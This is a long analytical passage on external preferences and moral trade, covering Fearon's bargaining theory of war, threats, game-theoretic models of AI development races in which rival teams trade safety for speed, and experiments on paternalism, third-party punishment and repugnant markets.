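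Trade also does little for two parties who value every galaxy equally but want to fill them with different things, such as Annie and Bob, who worship different gods. Annie loses as much by giving up a galaxy as she gains by receiving one. Even if their values were resource-compatible, meaning that one use of a galaxy was almost ideal for both, each would still at most double what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find one use that was nearly ideal for all of them, which Forethought thinks is unlikely.

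Such parties may become more common as people get richer and satisfy their other wants. Forethought therefore sees an advantage in bargaining early. People who bargain today might get most of what they want from goods they can soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods, and what they still want will be much harder to supply.

### When people like what their neighbours do

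The number *c* can also be negative, as with a moral public good, when people are glad of what others do with their galaxies. In the example of a million galaxy owners, each gained a thousandfold when they all switched from simulations of themselves to something that everyone valued. A person who didn't care what happened in other people's galaxies would have gained nothing from that deal.

Forethought also works through a more realistic case, in which 10 billion people share $100 trillion. Each has $10,000 and the tastes of the man in the last section, who spent $400 on basics and the rest on simulations of himself. They also value a shared good, but a dollar spent on it is worth five billion times less to them than a dollar spent on simulations, so nobody acting alone spends anything on it. If they vote on a tax that everyone has to pay, each dollar of tax per person raises $10 billion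 for the shared good, which is worth twice as much to each voter as a dollar spent on simulations. They will vote to keep $100 each for basics and spend the remaining $99 trillion on the shared good. A dictator with the same tastes and all the money would spend nothing on it, because he has nobody to share the cost with.

Without a tax, each person has a reason to cheat. Suppose a million people each own one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of the shared good at 1 point, whoever owns it, and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million points. An owner who secretly keeps his simulations gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. Every owner has the same reason to cheat, and if they all do, each gets only 1,000.

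A contract doesn't easily solve this. If it takes effect only when all million owners sign, every signature matters, but a single owner can block it. If 900,000 signatures are enough, everyone hopes to be among the 100,000 who enjoy the shared good without contributing. People can also falsely claim not to value the good, and advanced technology might even let someone alter his own mind to make the claim true. Forethought expects social pressure to work only in communities of up to a few thousand people.

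People who share a local good may also prefer to fund it instead of something everyone wants. Suppose a nationalist has a billion fellow nationals who feel as he does, in a world of 10 billion people, and values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as something everyone wants. Pooling with the whole world would multiply his dollar ten times as much as pooling with the nationalists, but that is too little to offset his hundredfold preference, so he will pool with the nationalists.

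The same arithmetic applies to things people dislike. A million Wardens who each slightly dislike the Makers' digital minds might spend little on opposing them individually, but could vote for a tax to fund a campaign against them. Forethought mentions that people might also join forces to punish wrongdoers excessively. In such cases free-riding protects the targets, because it makes campaigns against them hard to fund, just as it does charities.

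### Why opposed wants are not enough to start a war

As Fearon shows, the Wardens' hatred of the Makers' way of life would not fully explain a war between them, even if no deal could make the Wardens happy. Both sides lose something by fighting, so if they could foresee how a war would probably end, they could agree to something like that result beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of a war also has to include what stopped the two sides from reaching such an agreement.

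He gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. More generally, suppose the Wardens win a war with probability *p*, and the Wardens' losses from fighting are *a* and the Makers' are *b*, measured as fractions of what the prize is worth to each side. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both will prefer a peaceful division to war if it gives the Wardens between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*.

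Stronger wants make the range narrower relative to the prize, because they raise the prize's value relative to the cost of war. If the prize is worth $10,000 and a war still costs each side $20, both sides prefer a split to war only if each gets between $4,980 and $5,020. This leaves much less room for error, but there is still a range however much the two sides want the prize.

Fearon assumes that people can divide the prize and that half of it is worth at least as much as an even chance of all of it. This doesn't hold for a Warden who wants no digital minds anywhere. Every split is worth nothing to her, and fighting is worth $30, so no division of territory will keep her at peace. A lottery seems to solve this. If the two sides toss a coin and the winner decides for the whole universe, the toss is worth $50 to each, which is better than fighting.

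If the Wardens lose the toss, peace is worth nothing to them and war is still worth $30, so they will fight anyway. The Makers know this and have no reason to agree to the toss. Both sides would gain from a binding promise to accept the result, but nobody can enforce one.

This is an example of a *commitment problem*, one of the two explanations for war between rational opponents that Fearon finds convincing. The other is that each side has private information and a reason to mislead the other about it. Suppose each side is sure it would win, so that fighting seems worth $80 to each. Then no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but a side that reveals how it plans to win helps the other side stop it. A side can also gain by seeming readier to fight than it is.

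People can misrepresent their moral wants in the same way. In the table above, Wardens with a *c* of 10 would let the Makers have all the distant resources, while Wardens with a *c* of 999 would concede only an extra 5%. So Wardens who mind a little have a reason to pretend they mind a great deal. If the Makers expect this, they may not believe Wardens who do mind that much. Fearon points out that states sometimes fight a costly war partly to show they meant what they said.

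### Promises from a side that will soon be stronger

Fearon's account of preventive war matters most for a race to build powerful technology. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, but the Makers know that by next year the Wardens will have a system that gives them a 95% chance of winning. Suppose also that controlling all the disputed galaxies is worth 1 point in the first year and that each later year is worth 10% less than the one before, so controlling them forever is worth 10 points.

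If the Makers fight now, they have an even chance of winning those 10 points, which is worth 5 points minus the harm the war does them. If they wait, the most the Wardens can offer them is control of everything this year, which is worth 1 point. From next year the Wardens will be so much stronger that the Makers will have to accept a twentieth of the galaxies at most, and less or nothing if war would harm them much. Waiting is therefore worth between 1 and 1.45 points. The Makers will fight now unless the war would do them about 4 points of harm, which is equivalent to losing control of everything for nearly five years.

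Both sides would be better off if the Wardens could make a binding promise to go on sharing equally. The Wardens might offer this sincerely, but they can't stop themselves from asking for more once they are strong enough to get it. The Makers might therefore fight even if they understand the Wardens, don't think them greedy and don't fear an attack. Fearon says that the declining side fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

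A related problem arises when whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust through years of good behavior, because trusting the wrong person even once can be fatal. Fearon doubts that this problem has often been enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914, when many leaders believed strongly in attacking first. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

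He also discusses disputes over things that would make their owner stronger. Powell (2006) argues that the three problems share the same basic mechanism. One of his examples of bargaining over future power is Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis of 1938.

The cosmic division has a problem because galaxies are also a source of power. The utilitarians who take all the other galaxies would eventually have vastly more resources than the people in the Milky Way. If they later wanted the Milky Way as well, perhaps only distance would protect it. The people in the Milky Way might foresee this, and their best time to object would be before anyone sets out.

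A rising side can sometimes reassure the other by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon thinks this is why European states that gained territory used to compensate their rivals. A company or state about to build a far stronger AI system could similarly share it, or let its rivals control part of it. This is easier for someone who wants wealth, because they can give up a good deal and still be rich, while someone who wants a rule to hold everywhere needs to keep enough strength to enforce it.

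### Threats

Caring about what happens in other people's territory also makes a person easier to blackmail. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob cared only about his own galaxies and could defend them, this threat would have no effect on him.

The threat might also take few resources. Suppose Alice would need only 1% of her galaxies to carry it out, and Bob would hate the result as much as losing a third of his own. She can ask him for almost a third of everything he has, and if he agrees, she doesn't have to use any of her galaxies. Anyone, anywhere could threaten a person with universe-wide preferences in this way.

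Threats differ from trades in what would have happened otherwise. If the Wardens pay the Makers not to create digital minds that the Makers wanted, both sides gain. If the Makers had no interest in digital minds until they learned that the Wardens would pay to prevent them, the Wardens would have been better off without the Makers.

Moral trade between friends can raise the same question. Ord distinguishes *factual trust*, Victoria's confidence that Paul really has stopped eating meat, from *counterfactual trust*, her confidence that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. She can check what he eats, and they could each put money in escrow that they would lose if they cheated. But nobody can check what Paul would have done without the deal, and he may not know himself. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this. He also mentions a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the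 hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this couldn't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed their offers were doing harm. Bob has more to lose by refusing, because Alice might carry out her threat.

Forethought thinks that even a few carried-out threats could spoil a very good future, especially for people who think bad things weigh more than good ones. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats. Someone who counts one unit of the bad as heavily as a hundred units of the good would score this future at 99 − 100 = −1, and would prefer an empty universe. Forethought admits it hasn't studied threats in depth, and says little has been published about them because people worry that discussing threats makes them more likely. It also isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented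 threats, or that such a system would last.

### Could superintelligence make contracts unbreakable?

Most of these difficulties would be smaller if people could bind themselves to agreements. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make this possible with "iron-clad contracts", and that AI delegates could find and negotiate far more deals than people can. In principle, two rivals could jointly build a machine that enforces their agreement, inspect its design, and send a copy with every expedition. The loser of the coin toss would then have to accept the result, and the Wardens could make a binding promise today to share equally next year.

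Such a machine would solve the problem of factual trust if it could see everything that matters. For an agreement about digital minds, it would have to look inside every computer in every galaxy. Sen worried about the state checking whether Prude was really reading his book, and this would be similar surveillance on a far larger scale.

An enforcer would not solve some of the other problems. It can't reveal what Paul would have done without the deal, or how much the Wardens really care about digital minds. Nor can it make a deal attractive to two parties whose wants leave them nothing to exchange. Forethought doubts that voluntary funding would work for moral public goods, even assuming that superintelligence can make commitments credible. An owner may still prefer not to sign, or may modify his own mind so that he has no reason to.

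Unbreakable commitments would also help blackmailers. Bob might refuse to pay Alice today because he doubts she would waste 1% of her galaxies on hurting animals once he had said no. If she can bind herself to do it, he has to believe her. Forethought's list of ways to make threats includes binding commitments and groups changing themselves to want what the other side dreads. Bob could use the same technology to bind himself never to pay. The outcome might then depend on who committed first, and if neither knew of the other's commitment in time, Alice would carry out the threat.

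Timing is a problem for rivals too. The Makers need a promise from the Wardens this year, while the two sides are still evenly matched. If only a superintelligent system can make that promise unbreakable, there may be no such system until the Wardens build one. By then the Wardens will be stronger and have little reason to sign. If the Wardens offer to build the enforcer, the Makers have to trust a machine that they may not be able to understand, built by the people it is supposed to restrain. An earlier agreement would have to rely on older methods, such as inspections, escrow, and sharing the technology.

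## Race models: what it does to safety when a rival's success counts as a loss

If the Wardens and the Makers can't rely on each other's promises, each may try to build the powerful system first. One way to get ahead is to spend less time making it safe, which risks an accident that ruins both sides. Game theorists have modelled how much care rivals would take.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took, so a winner with a safety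 level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if its own AI comes first and works safely;
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI comes first and works safely;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that *e* could be above 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave such teams out of the model.

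### When cutting corners pays

A smaller case with invented numbers shows what enmity does. Suppose the Makers take full precautions. If the Wardens do too, each side has an even chance of winning. If the Wardens cut corners, their chance rises to 0.8, but their AI then causes a disaster with probability *r* if they win. Their expected payoffs are:

- with full precautions, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.5*e*;
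- with corners cut, 0.8 × (1 − *r*) + 0.2 × (1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.8*r* − 0.2*e*.

Cutting corners is better when 0.3*e* is greater than 0.8*r*, which means the risk *r* must be below 0.375*e*. Wardens who don't care who wins will accept no risk. Wardens with an enmity of 0.5 will accept a risk of up to about 19%, and those with an enmity of 1 will accept up to 37.5%.

The limit is higher when the Makers are already cutting corners, because if the Wardens stay careful, the Makers will probably win and may cause the disaster anyway. Suppose each side wins half the time when both cut corners, and a careful side wins only 20% of the time against a careless one. The Wardens will then cut corners too whenever *r* is below 0.3*e* / (0.2 + 0.3*e*), which is 60% when *e* is 1.

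At an enmity of 1, each side cuts corners whatever the other does if the risk is below 37.5%. Each then has the same even chance of winning as if both had been careful, but they also face the danger. If the risk is between 37.5% and 60%, each side is careful if it expects the other to be, and cuts corners if it doesn't.

### What the full model predicts

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number μ. If μ is small, skill matters little and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

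Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This could happen in AI research, where people may know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *d* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Halving the enmity therefore doubles each team's safety, up to full safety.

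Their formulas imply these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 0.5:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| almost 0 | 0% | 67% | almost 0% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. The race is safest when the teams know nothing. When they know everything, the most capable team wins, but it takes only as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.8 when enmity is 0.25.

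In the middle column, the chance of disaster stays at 67% even when the teams hardly mind who wins. In that equilibrium, weaker teams take less care, and the scores are so close that a team taking noticeably more care would lose to a weaker, more reckless one. If enmity is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes full precautions. Not caring who wins therefore doesn't guarantee a safe race, because each team also has to expect the others to be careful.

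More teams usually make disaster more likely. When nobody knows any team's capability, and μ and enmity are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (high μ). Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When μ is 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

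Armstrong and colleagues argue that friendlier teams build safer AI. They suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Two sources of enmity

Their model treats enmity as a single number and doesn't explain where it comes from. One can split enmity into two parts, although neither they nor the later modellers do so. When a rival succeeds, a team's personal preferences suffer because it gets a smaller share of what the AI produces, and its external preferences may suffer too if it dislikes what the rival does with its success.

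Suppose the winner gets 90% of all wealth and the loser 10%, and a disaster is worth nothing. A Warden values her own wealth *W* at *W*/(*W* + 1), the formula with a ceiling from earlier. She also loses 0.3 if the Makers win, because they will create digital minds, which she thinks is wrong. The last column uses the corner-cutting example above, with a careful rival.

| Total wealth after AI | Enmity from her share | Enmity from the digital minds | Total enmity | Highest risk of disaster she would accept |
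|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 11% |

If she didn't object to the digital minds, the highest risk of disaster she would accept would fall from 17% to 0.3%, and then to about one in 300,000, as everyone got richer. But she does object to them, so she will accept an 11% risk however rich everyone becomes.

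This result depends on the ceiling. If she valued each unit of wealth as much as the last, the part of her enmity that comes from her share would stay at 0.89 however much there was to divide. If every doubling of wealth added the same value, with no limit, both parts would shrink as wealth grew. She would still count the digital minds as a loss of 0.3, but a disaster would destroy more and more value, so the 0.3 would matter less by comparison and she would have a much stronger reason not to gamble. In a draft thesis, a student named Currie similarly concludes that rivals stop racing once they are rich enough, provided that racing raises what they can consume.

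Preferences about the whole universe can push enmity much higher. Someone who wants as much as possible of some good may think that a rival will use every galaxy for something worthless. To them, the rival's success is about as bad as a disaster, so *e* is close to 1 at any level of wealth. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible may think that a cruel rival's success would be worse than a disaster, so *e* is above 1. In the corner-cutting example, a team with an enmity of 2 would accept a 75% risk. Above about 2.7, it would cut corners even if winning meant certain disaster, to keep the other side from winning.

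The model fails altogether for a person who wants only that a practice never happen. A disaster that killed everyone would usually satisfy that want, so it couldn't be their worst outcome. Few people are like that, since most also want to live.

An external want can also lower enmity. If both teams mainly want to end disease, each will be nearly as pleased by the other's success as by its own. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues list are therefore not interchangeable. Sharing the technology makes the loser richer, but the Warden would still object to what the Makers do with theirs, so she needs an agreement about aims.

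### States that fall behind

Races between states take time, and a state that is behind may catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to build a risky technology, such as AI weapons. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, except that *e* must be below 1, so a state always prefers losing to a disaster.

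Most changes to this model can make the race either safer or more dangerous, depending on the other conditions. The exception is enmity, which raises the risk of disaster whenever it has any effect. In the paper's example of an American weapons programme, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with the United States, whereas Russia might. Both would lose the race, so the difference must lie in what each expects or feels about a world in which America wins. Russia could fear for its own security or dislike how America would use its power, and the model can't distinguish between these motives.

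Enmity also affects what a state does when it is behind. At moderate enmity, a state that is far behind gives up instead of taking risks, so the danger increases if it catches up. At high enmity, a state that is only slightly behind will gamble on an unsafe version and may push the leader into taking more risk, so the race gets safer if the two draw level.

Better safety research can even increase the total risk. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state does it while the gap lasts, and they deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. If researchers bring the risk just below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can, and the total risk is higher than before. At greater enmity, the states are more willing to deploy dangerous versions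 anyway, so an improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk. These enmity levels are illustrative, and nobody in this literature has measured the enmity between real rivals.

### Luck, and what rivals know

The advice to keep teams ignorant of one another depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead make a state's chance of winning depend on its lead and on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead helps. If their decisiveness parameter is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance. If it is 50, the same lead gives a 99.3% chance, and if it is infinite, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead guarantees a win.

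Two states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that learn they are close drastically reduce their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually less dangerous when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Secrecy can be safer when the race is very decisive, meaning that luck plays little part in building the technology.

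Enmity still reduces safety in their model. When neither state knows any capabilities, the formula for safety is the same as Armstrong and colleagues' for two teams, except that it also divides by a number that gets smaller as luck matters more. If that number is a half, both states take twice as much care, up to full safety, but doubling the enmity cancels the gain. The danger also grows if a careless loser can cause a disaster, a possibility the 2013 model rules out.

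The wartime atomic bomb shows how a belief about one rival can drive a race. Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the bomb, feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that this was very unlikely, but he and others stayed worried until the first test. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

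### Racing without caring how the rival lives

Suppose the competitors were indifferent to each other's way of life. Two models from 2026 suggest that they could still race dangerously.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each advance a technology until they choose to stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Nothing else affects the payoffs, so a firm cares what its rival does only because it affects the firm's own profits and survival.

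If each firm can see at once when the other stops, they go no further than the point at which a firm would rather stop even if it expected its rival to stand still. Competition for market share can still take them a long way. In one example, the prize grows by 30% for each unit of technology, continuously compounded. If the firms always split it evenly, they stop when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3 per period, but if their shares depend moderately on who is ahead, they can go on until the rate reaches 0.8.

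Things get worse when news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime, and it remains exposed to the disaster because its rival is still going. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. In one of the paper's examples, where a disaster arrives after one period on average, this can happen only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average. That delay is so long that slow news doesn't look like much of a threat by itself.

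A lack of trust matters much more. Suppose each firm suspects that the other will never stop under any circumstances. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, both firms always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

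Faster monitoring doesn't always help. Suppose each firm gives the other an 8% chance of being rational. If news of what the other firm is doing takes three periods on average to arrive, they can agree to stop together. If it takes only one, each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile for one firm only if the average delay is down to a little over half a period.

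Fudenberg and Koh use "crazy" for the type that never stops, but a team that thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster might behave much the same way. Two firms with no external wants could therefore still cause a disaster if each suspects the other of having them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they develop AGI faster and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

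According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AI could be catastrophic. Neither assumption concerns how a rival would use its AI. Dziuda explains that firms race at a loss because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Tan makes a similar point about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Great uncertainty normally makes investors wait, but a state gains little by waiting if its rival's failure would ruin it too.

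Both 2026 models support the conclusion that a dangerous race doesn't require external wants. The Warden in the table shows that such wants can be enough to cause one, since she would risk disaster even after her share had almost stopped mattering to her. Removing one source of rivalry can therefore leave the other in place. A treaty that settled every question about digital minds might not stop firms from racing for a bigger share of the market, and a generous division of profits might not make the Warden any less willing to risk disaster.

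Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also consider giving firms more resources, which might seem the closest thing in their model to abundance. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, they raise the risk of doom instead. The economists therefore discuss limiting the number of competitors before supporting those that remain. They add that a firm may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everybody lets it slow down without falling behind.

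The models differ on whether having fewer competitors improves safety. In an earlier paper by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that could destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make the players less reckless. The answer seems to depend on details such as whether new firms share a fixed pool of resources, as they do in the Chicago model.

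Polborn also finds that all players choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize far more than others, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If this is right, the enmity of an industry's most hostile member may matter more than the industry's average enmity. A single competitor with a strong preference about how the whole universe goes might make the race more dangerous for firms that only want to make money.

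## Do people pay to change how others live?

The enmity in the race models is an invented number, and so is the 9.5% of her wealth that a Warden would give up to keep her neighbours from creating digital minds. But economists and psychologists have studied milder preferences of the same kind for decades. They have let people restrict strangers' choices, let bystanders punish others at their own expense, and asked households what they would pay to protect places they will probably never see. The most useful studies are those in which people lose money by acting on their opinions, because telling an interviewer that a practice is wrong costs nothing.

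### Limiting a stranger's choices

In *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), 303 students in a Cologne laboratory decided which offers of money strangers could choose from. Each student saw sets of three offers that combined money today with money in six months. In one set, the offers were €15 later, or €2 today and €9 later, or €4 today and €2 later. The student could remove offers but had to leave at least one. Students could also write advice or mark an offer as a bad idea, so nobody had to remove an offer to express an opinion. For about a quarter of the students, the experimenters carried out one decision on a real person.

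The students deleted the least patient offer 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% never deleted anything, while 45% acted as if they were setting a minimum level of patience. They generally believed that their limits helped. When they could raise or lower another stranger's fee by a euro at no cost to themselves, 86% raised it.

The students mostly imposed their own ideals on strangers. Ambuehl and colleagues had already measured how patient each student was with their own money. Among those who deleted offers, the most patient let strangers take about one euro less today than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was five euros. The opposite would have happened if students had mainly wanted to protect strangers from temptations that the students themselves couldn't resist.

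The students who never interfered still had external preferences. When they had to pick a single offer on a stranger's behalf, their judgements about what was good for the stranger were much like everyone else's. They chose not to impose these preferences, as Sen hoped enough people would.

The students also misjudged how much they were imposing, partly because they assumed that strangers' tastes resembled their own. On average, those who deleted offers overestimated the effect, thinking their limits would change 9.5% of strangers' choices when the true figure was 5.6%. But 29.5% of the most patient quarter, who had the strictest ideals, underestimated it, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

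Deleting an offer cost the students nothing, and the sums were small, so the experiment shows that many people want to steer others but not that they would pay to do it. The students' choices do seem related to their politics. Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 participants about taxes in Switzerland, where they didn't live, and told them to assume the taxes would leave the Swiss budget unchanged. About 84% favoured a higher tax on tobacco, 72% a tax on sugary drinks and 54% a higher tax on alcohol. Those who had set stricter limits in the laboratory were more likely to support the taxes, and smokers were less keen on the tobacco tax.

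### Paying to punish

Bystanders paid to punish others in an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran in Zurich and reported in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). They divided 66 students into groups of three. The first player had 100 points and could give up to half to the second, who had none. The third, the bystander, had 50 points and could spend some to punish the first player, who lost three points for each point spent. Everybody was anonymous and played only once, so a bystander who cared only about money would have spent nothing. The instructions used the term "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment.

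About 60% of the bystanders paid to punish any gift smaller than half. When the first player kept everything, bystanders spent an average of 14 points, 28% of what they had, to take 42 points from that player. The first player still finished with 58 points, more than the 50 left after an even split, so one bystander's punishment didn't make selfishness unprofitable. Two bystanders would have made it unprofitable if each had spent as much as one did alone, but each might have preferred to leave the punishing to the other.

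People spent more on punishment when they had lost money themselves. In a follow-up with 92 students, some could punish the player who had short-changed them, and others could punish a player who had short-changed somebody else. For every ten points a player withheld from an even split, victims spent 4.5 more points on punishment and bystanders spent 2.1 more. The victims punished severely enough that a player earned the most by splitting evenly.

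The bystanders may have envied a player who ended up richer than they were, but envy can't explain another of Fehr and Fischbacher's results. Twenty-four bystanders, each with 40 points, watched two players in a prisoner's dilemma. About 46% paid to punish a player who had cheated a cooperative partner. When both players had cheated, each was left with 25 points, less than the bystanders had, and 21% of the bystanders still paid to punish them.

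The participants were small groups of students playing for a few francs, and only 22 people in the first experiment were bystanders. The players they punished had treated someone else unfairly, whereas Lewd's reading leaves nobody worse off except people who mind what he reads. The experiments show that strangers will pay to enforce a shared rule of fairness. This makes it plausible, but no more than plausible, that they would pay to stop a practice whose participants are all content.

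### Trades between willing adults

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction *repugnant* if some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should, even though it may do the objectors no easily measurable harm. Such an objection nearly fits the definition of an external preference, and governments often act on such preferences.

Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, surveyed about 500 people each in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. Respondents read three stories about Maria, a married mother in the Philippines:

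- Maria becomes a surrogate mother for a couple from a rich country, because the wife's career as a model makes pregnancy inconvenient.
- A man from a rich country, who often travels to the Philippines for work, pays Maria for sex.
- Maria's husband and a man from a rich country both need a kidney, and neither wife can donate to her own husband, so the couples exchange kidneys. The rich country's insurer pays for everything out of what it saves on dialysis.

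At least three quarters of respondents in every country thought the kidney exchange should be legal. Smaller majorities supported legal surrogacy. Fewer than half of respondents in the United States and the Philippines wanted prostitution to be legal, and opinion in Spain was too evenly split to tell which side had the majority.

The laws were almost the opposite. Of the three transactions, prostitution was the only one banned in the United States and the Philippines, and the only one fully permitted in Germany and Spain. The votes of people who object are therefore a poor guide to what their governments forbid. Roth and Wang warn that how a question describes a transaction affects the answers, and that people might vote differently in a referendum after a campaign. Their Philippine sample was also unusual, with half under 25 and nearly two thirds holding a college degree.

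Most people who object to a practice would presumably put up with it if the benefits were large enough. In *Paying for Kidneys* (2019), Elías, Lacetera and Macis tested this on 2,666 American residents, chosen to match the population by sex, age, race and education. Paying kidney donors is illegal everywhere except Iran, and in the United States several thousand people a year die while waiting for a transplant. Each respondent considered one system in which either a public agency or the patient would pay donors $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in a form such as tax credits. Respondents then said whether they would prefer it to the existing system at each of five numbers of transplants a year, from 19,000, roughly the number at the time, to 38,000, enough to meet the whole need.

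The benefit did change some minds. Support rose from 57% with no extra transplants to about 70% when nobody had to go without. But these averages conceal very different people:

- 46% favoured paying donors at every level, even if it produced no extra kidneys;
- 21% opposed it at every level;
- 18% opposed it at first and came round as the number of transplants rose;
- 4.5% moved the other way;
- 11% followed no clear pattern.

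Elías and colleagues describe each respondent by two numbers. Π is how much better or worse she finds the proposed system itself than the current one, and ρ is what each extra transplant is worth to her. With *Q* extra transplants, she supports the change if Π + ρ*Q* is greater than zero. Someone with a mildly negative Π and a positive ρ switches sides when *Q* gets large enough. Two kinds of opponents never switch. Some have a positive ρ but a Π so negative that they would need a larger *Q* than the survey could offer, since *Q* stops when every patient has a kidney. Others have a negative Π and a negative ρ, because each additional sale of a kidney makes things worse in their eyes, so no number of transplants would change their minds.

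The survey doesn't show how many of the 21% belong to each kind, but it offers some clues. This group's moral concerns hardly varied with the number of transplants. Its members were also less likely than supporters to give weight to the values that Elías and colleagues associate with judging acts by their results.

Elías and colleagues added a test with real money. They offered respondents an extra dollar if they would let the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Only 21.4% of the people who always opposed payment accepted, compared with 42.9% of the others. The rest of the opponents gave up a dollar rather than let the foundation receive one. But more than half of the others also refused, so many refusals must have had other causes, such as distrust of an unfamiliar charity. The gap of about 21 points is therefore better evidence of principled opposition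 than the share of opponents who refused, and it applies only to a stake of one dollar.

Support depended more on who paid than on the size of the payment, which made no clear difference. When a public agency paid, 64% supported a system that added no transplants and 77% supported one that provided enough for everyone. When the patient paid, the figures were 49% and 63%. Making the patient pay therefore reduced support about as much as doubling the number of transplants increased it. Respondents worried mainly that the system would be unfair to patients, presumably because some could not afford a kidney.

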